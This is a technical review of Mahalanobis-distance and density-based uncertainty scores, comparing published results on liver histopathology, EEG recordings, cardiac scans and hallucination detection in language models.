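Before human trials, pathologists examine tissue from treated animals for signs of damage. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, built a system that labels each pixel in a slide of mouse liver as healthy, as a known lesion or as unfamiliar. They used 742 slides from 44 earlier studies and tested the system on studies held out of training. The unfamiliar tissue showed either apoptosis (the death of single cells) or artefacts such as folds and blur.

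The network was DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer with 768 features, adapted by training a small number of extra weights. The method divided each feature vector by its length, as Mahalanobis++ does, then fitted a mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes. The score was the distance from the feature vector to the mean of the predicted class.

A single cutoff for all classes flagged 28% of known-lesion pixels as unfamiliar, because known lesions had more unusual scores than healthy tissue. A separate cutoff for each predicted class reduced this to 3.6%, but the share of unfamiliar pixels labelled as a known lesion rose from 0.7% to 10.5%. The table compares different scores, all using separate cutoffs. KL matching compares an input's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class.

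| Score | Abnormal tissue called healthy | Unfamiliar tissue called healthy | Healthy tissue flagged | Known lesions mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 3.32% | 30.05% | 0.33% | 5.04% |
| Energy | 2.38% | 20.69% | 0.28% | 5.71% |
| KL matching | 4.40% | 40.98% | 0.45% | 4.04% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.16% | 0.11% | 0.35% | 6.07% |

The Mahalanobis score missed far less unfamiliar tissue than the others, but it raised slightly more false alarms than the energy score and mislabelled more known lesions than any other score. The first column weights unfamiliar tissue the same as each known class, and nearly all the differences in that column come from unfamiliar tissue. The test set contained only 78 marked regions of unfamiliar tissue, so the exact error rates are less certain than the ranking.

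The best results also required many passes through the network. Graf and colleagues averaged the features and predictions over 36 shifted views of each tile, which raised the time per slide from 3.2 to 83 minutes. With one view and a single cutoff, the Mahalanobis score misclassified 0.65% of abnormal tissue as healthy, still less than the next-best method's 1.64%.

They did not test an ensemble, which they considered infeasible because of limited GPU memory. But they trained five networks to measure variation between runs. Running those networks one after another should need no more memory than running one, and would take less time than processing 36 shifted views. An ensemble would therefore have been a reasonable comparison.

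### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a convolutional network to classify two-second EEG segments as normal or abnormal, using recordings from more than 2,300 people. They then altered the test recordings to mimic mistakes that could happen in a clinic, such as swapping electrodes or applying the wrong filter.

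For the Mahalanobis score, they fitted class means and a tied covariance to features of validation recordings, taken just before the output layer and not scaled by length. Their strongest competitor, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a separate generative network trained on recordings without labels. It runs this network backwards to turn a recording into noise, then tests whether the noise looks Gaussian.

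The table gives AUROCs for telling altered recordings from the originals, using the strongest version of each alteration that had several levels.

| Alteration | Softmax | Mahalanobis | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.989 |
| All electrodes shuffled | 0.526 | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Voltages measured between pairs of electrodes | 0.752 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
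| Slow waves below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.446 | 0.285 | 0.872 |
| Fast waves above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.990 |

The Mahalanobis score beat the softmax on four of the five alterations but lost to SITN on all five. When the filter removed slow waves, the altered recordings usually scored as more familiar than the originals. Stronger filtering made this worse, and on a second dataset of 1,122 people, using a network that diagnosed dementia, the AUROC fell to 0.153.

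Bomatter and Gouk do not explain this failure. Filtering may have removed much of the signal's variation and so moved the features towards the class means. If so, a typicality test might catch the filtered recordings, because it also flags unusually small distances.

SITN takes much more computation, because it needs a second network and runs it for 100 steps per segment. It was also poor at finding errors on unaltered recordings, where softmax confidence worked better. The next table shows the results when the system left unclassified any segment that failed either test. Half of the mixed data had the wrong sampling rate.

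| Rule | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, mixed data | Share of mixed data classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify everything | 80.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Reject by softmax | 83.8% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| Reject by SITN | 80.8% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| Reject by either | 84.1% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

This supports using separate scores for novelty and ambiguity, as DDU does, but not using the Gaussian score to detect novelty in EEG data. The study did not include an ensemble or MC dropout.

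### Heart scans

Dawood, Ruijsink and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks*, tested a network they call DDU, but their version only adds spectral normalisation to the fully connected layers. It takes its confidence from the softmax, and they don't describe fitting a Gaussian to the features. They had no unfamiliar data, so they measured accuracy and calibration only on familiar scans.

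The two medical tasks used a three-dimensional ResNet-50. The first was to find image artefacts in blood-flow scans from 910 patients, and the second was to classify heart scans from 150 patients as normal or as showing one of four diseases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Task | Network | Balanced accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Ordinary | 65% | 0.31 |
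| Artefacts | Spectral normalisation | 73% | 0.23 |
| Artefacts | Ensemble of ten | 69% | 0.20 |
| Diagnosis | Ordinary | 74% | 0.18 |
| Diagnosis | Spectral normalisation | 76% | 0.13 |
| Diagnosis | Ensemble of ten | 80% | 0.15 |

Spectral normalisation did better than the ordinary network on both tasks. Spectral normalisation and the ensemble each had better accuracy on one task and better calibration on one task. The test sets were small, with about 91 patients for artefacts and 50 for diagnosis, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a difference between methods. The results are a reason to try spectral normalisation on such scans, but they provide no evidence on whether feature density would flag a heart unlike those in the training data.

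### Hidden states as feature vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector called a hidden state, which depends on the token and its context. These hidden states serve as the feature vectors.

An answer contains many tokens, so an engineer has to choose between scoring the whole answer and scoring each token. For whole answers, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) suggests averaging the last layer's hidden states over the generated tokens. An engineer can instead compute a distance for each token and average the distances. Averaging the hidden states first can cancel unusual values in individual tokens.

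Language models also have no obvious equivalent of image classes such as "dog" and "truck". Researchers usually fit a single Gaussian to all the texts, although they could treat every possible next token as a class. For the relative Mahalanobis score, they fit the background Gaussian to general web text instead of to all the training classes.

### Summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this on two encoder-decoder models, one that summarised BBC news articles and one that translated English into French. For each model, they averaged the encoder's hidden states to represent the input and the decoder's to represent the output, then fitted one Gaussian to the input averages and another to the output averages.

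The usual alternative was perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it produced. The summarisation model had learned from BBC articles, but its perplexity was generally lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and it sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The table gives AUROCs for detecting text from other sources. The feature-based scores use the outputs for summaries and the inputs for translations, while perplexity always uses the output.

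| Task | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Summaries | Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Computing texts | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 |
| Translation | Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| Translation | Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 |

The distances detected unfamiliar text well, except for legal texts, which shared much of their vocabulary with the training data. The model also translated legal texts well, so their low scores were appropriate for predicting errors, even though they count as detection failures. Ren and colleagues also tested an ensemble-based score, which detected unfamiliar text less well than the relative distance.

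They then asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources. They compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

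On familiar articles, the distance contained almost no information about the quality of a summary. It helped when the sources were mixed, because summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text tended to be worse. Adding the two ranks worked better on the mixture than either score alone, and barely reduced performance on the BBC articles.

### False answers on familiar topics

Modern chatbots learn from so much text that many of their errors concern familiar topics. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in 1868, when the correct year is 1867. Its training data contain many biographies and dates, so the hidden states for either year may lie in a dense region. The density measures how common such hidden states are, so it may not reveal that the year is wrong for Curie.

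Averaging over tokens can hide an error even if the error changes the hidden state. Suppose each token has 4,096 independent Gaussian features, so its squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. For an answer of 20 independent tokens, the average squared distance has a standard deviation of about 20. If one wrong token raises its squared distance by 200, the average for the answer rises by only 10, about half a standard deviation.

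A true answer can also get a high score because its format or dialect is unusual. Predicting truth from the score therefore requires information about which hidden states accompany correct answers.

### Adding supervision to the distances

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, used correct answers in two ways. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on eleven datasets of questions and summaries.

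First, they fitted the Gaussians only to tokens from answers that were correct or of acceptable quality. The models' original training data is too large to use and usually not public, and a model may perform poorly on some of it. With this selection, a low distance indicates a resemblance to good answers instead of to the training data. On medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, selecting good answers improved the results by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale used below.

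They then trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from the distances:

1. Split the labelled answers into two parts.
2. Use one part to fit a Gaussian at every layer.
3. For each answer in the other part, compute every token's distance at every layer and average over the tokens.
4. Reduce the list of layer averages to 10 numbers and fit the regression to the answers' known quality.
5. Refit the Gaussians on all the labelled answers.

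The regression learns which layers matter for the task and in which direction. If correct answers tend to have larger distances at some layer, the regression can treat a large distance there as evidence that an answer is correct, which a density score cannot do. The probability the model assigned to its own answer can be an additional input.

The competing methods sample five answers to the same question. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) gives more weight to the parts that matter most for the meaning. The next table shows results for Llama. A value of 1 means that rejecting the most uncertain answers first improves the remaining answers as much as possible, and 0 means it works no better than rejecting answers at random.

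| Dataset | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | SAR | Distances, supervised | Distances and probability, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.380 | 0.424 | 0.455 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.007 | 0.192 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
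| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.465 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.669 | 0.710 | 0.394 | 0.702 |

The supervised distances alone did much worse than the answer's probability on trivia questions, where a false answer can look like a true one. Adding the probability to the distances removed that disadvantage, though SAR was still slightly better. On summaries of CNN articles, judged by factual consistency, the combined method scored 0.016, compared with 0.154 for SAR and 0.242 for perplexity.

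Without supervision and with averaged hidden states, the Mahalanobis score was close to random rejection on most datasets. This makes the comparison with sampling uneven, since the regression learned from 408 to 5,000 labelled texts from the same dataset, while the sampling methods used none. SAPLMA is a fairer comparison because it also uses labels, training a small network directly on the hidden states. The supervised distances did better than SAPLMA on five of the six datasets in the table and worse on trivia, so their performance does not seem to come from the labels alone.

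The distances are also much faster to compute. The complete supervised methods added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate one answer, while semantic entropy added 350% and SAR added 700%. The time saved is worthwhile for a system that answers many similar questions and has labels for some of them.

The advantage is much less reliable on a new task. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on the other ten datasets, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 achieved by using the answer's probability alone. Its score on medical questions fell from 0.575 to 0.304, also below that of the probability alone. A more cautious version, which uses only the probability when the distance score is low, avoided these losses. But its score was within about 0.06 of the probability's in six of seven tests, so its main benefit was on the multiple-choice exams, where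 it scored 0.770.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found a similar weakness in other detectors trained on hidden states. Detectors with settings tuned on one dataset did no better than guessing on another. More complex detectors had no clear advantage over linear ones, which suggests that the problem is what the detector learns from the labels rather than the simplicity of the regression.

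### Newer work on hallucination

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores, including some based on Gaussian densities and Mahalanobis distances. It defines a hallucination as a statement that lacks support, either in a document given to the model or in the knowledge the model should have from training. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination if the document does not support it.

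In tests of three models on four tasks, the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak. The ranking of the scores changed substantially between tasks and models. The models were chosen because human-annotated answers from them already existed. All were versions of Llama 2 or Mistral with at most 13 billion weights, so the ranking may not apply to current models.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small model to predict the distribution of meanings that a language model's sampled answers would have. The density it predicts measures how much the possible answers differ rather than how familiar the input is. The sampling happens during training, so a new question needs only one pass, which takes less computation than sampling several answers. Like sampling, though, the method will make a model appear certain if it repeats the same false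 answer every time.

*Anatomy of a Lie* (2026) fits a Gaussian mixture to measurements of how models process questions about images, using BIC to choose the number of clusters. The paper reports that low density under the mixture identified hallucinations better than all the other methods it compared. The measurements include the model's uncertainty about its answer, so this result does not show that the density of ordinary hidden states would work as well.

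### Evidence from live use

All of these medical and language results come from collected datasets. In the test closest to practice, Graf and colleagues applied their system to slides from an earlier drug study. The system detected the same dose-dependent damage that a pathologist had diagnosed, but it also flagged some healthy tissue with little stored sugar as unfamiliar. In other slides, it detected dying cells that nobody had marked, which a pathologist confirmed.

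The researchers did not test the system in its intended roles, as a second check beside a pathologist or an early screen for toxicity, and they left measuring the effect on pathologists' workload to future research. The EEG study used artificially created unfamiliar data, and the language studies used benchmark questions and texts.

None of these studies followed a score in routine use, and published evidence from such use appears to be very scarce. A trial would have to record how often the score triggers an alarm, how people respond and which errors still get through. The alarm rate could differ considerably from the laboratory rate, because scanners, patients and users' questions change over time while the fitted Gaussians stay the same.
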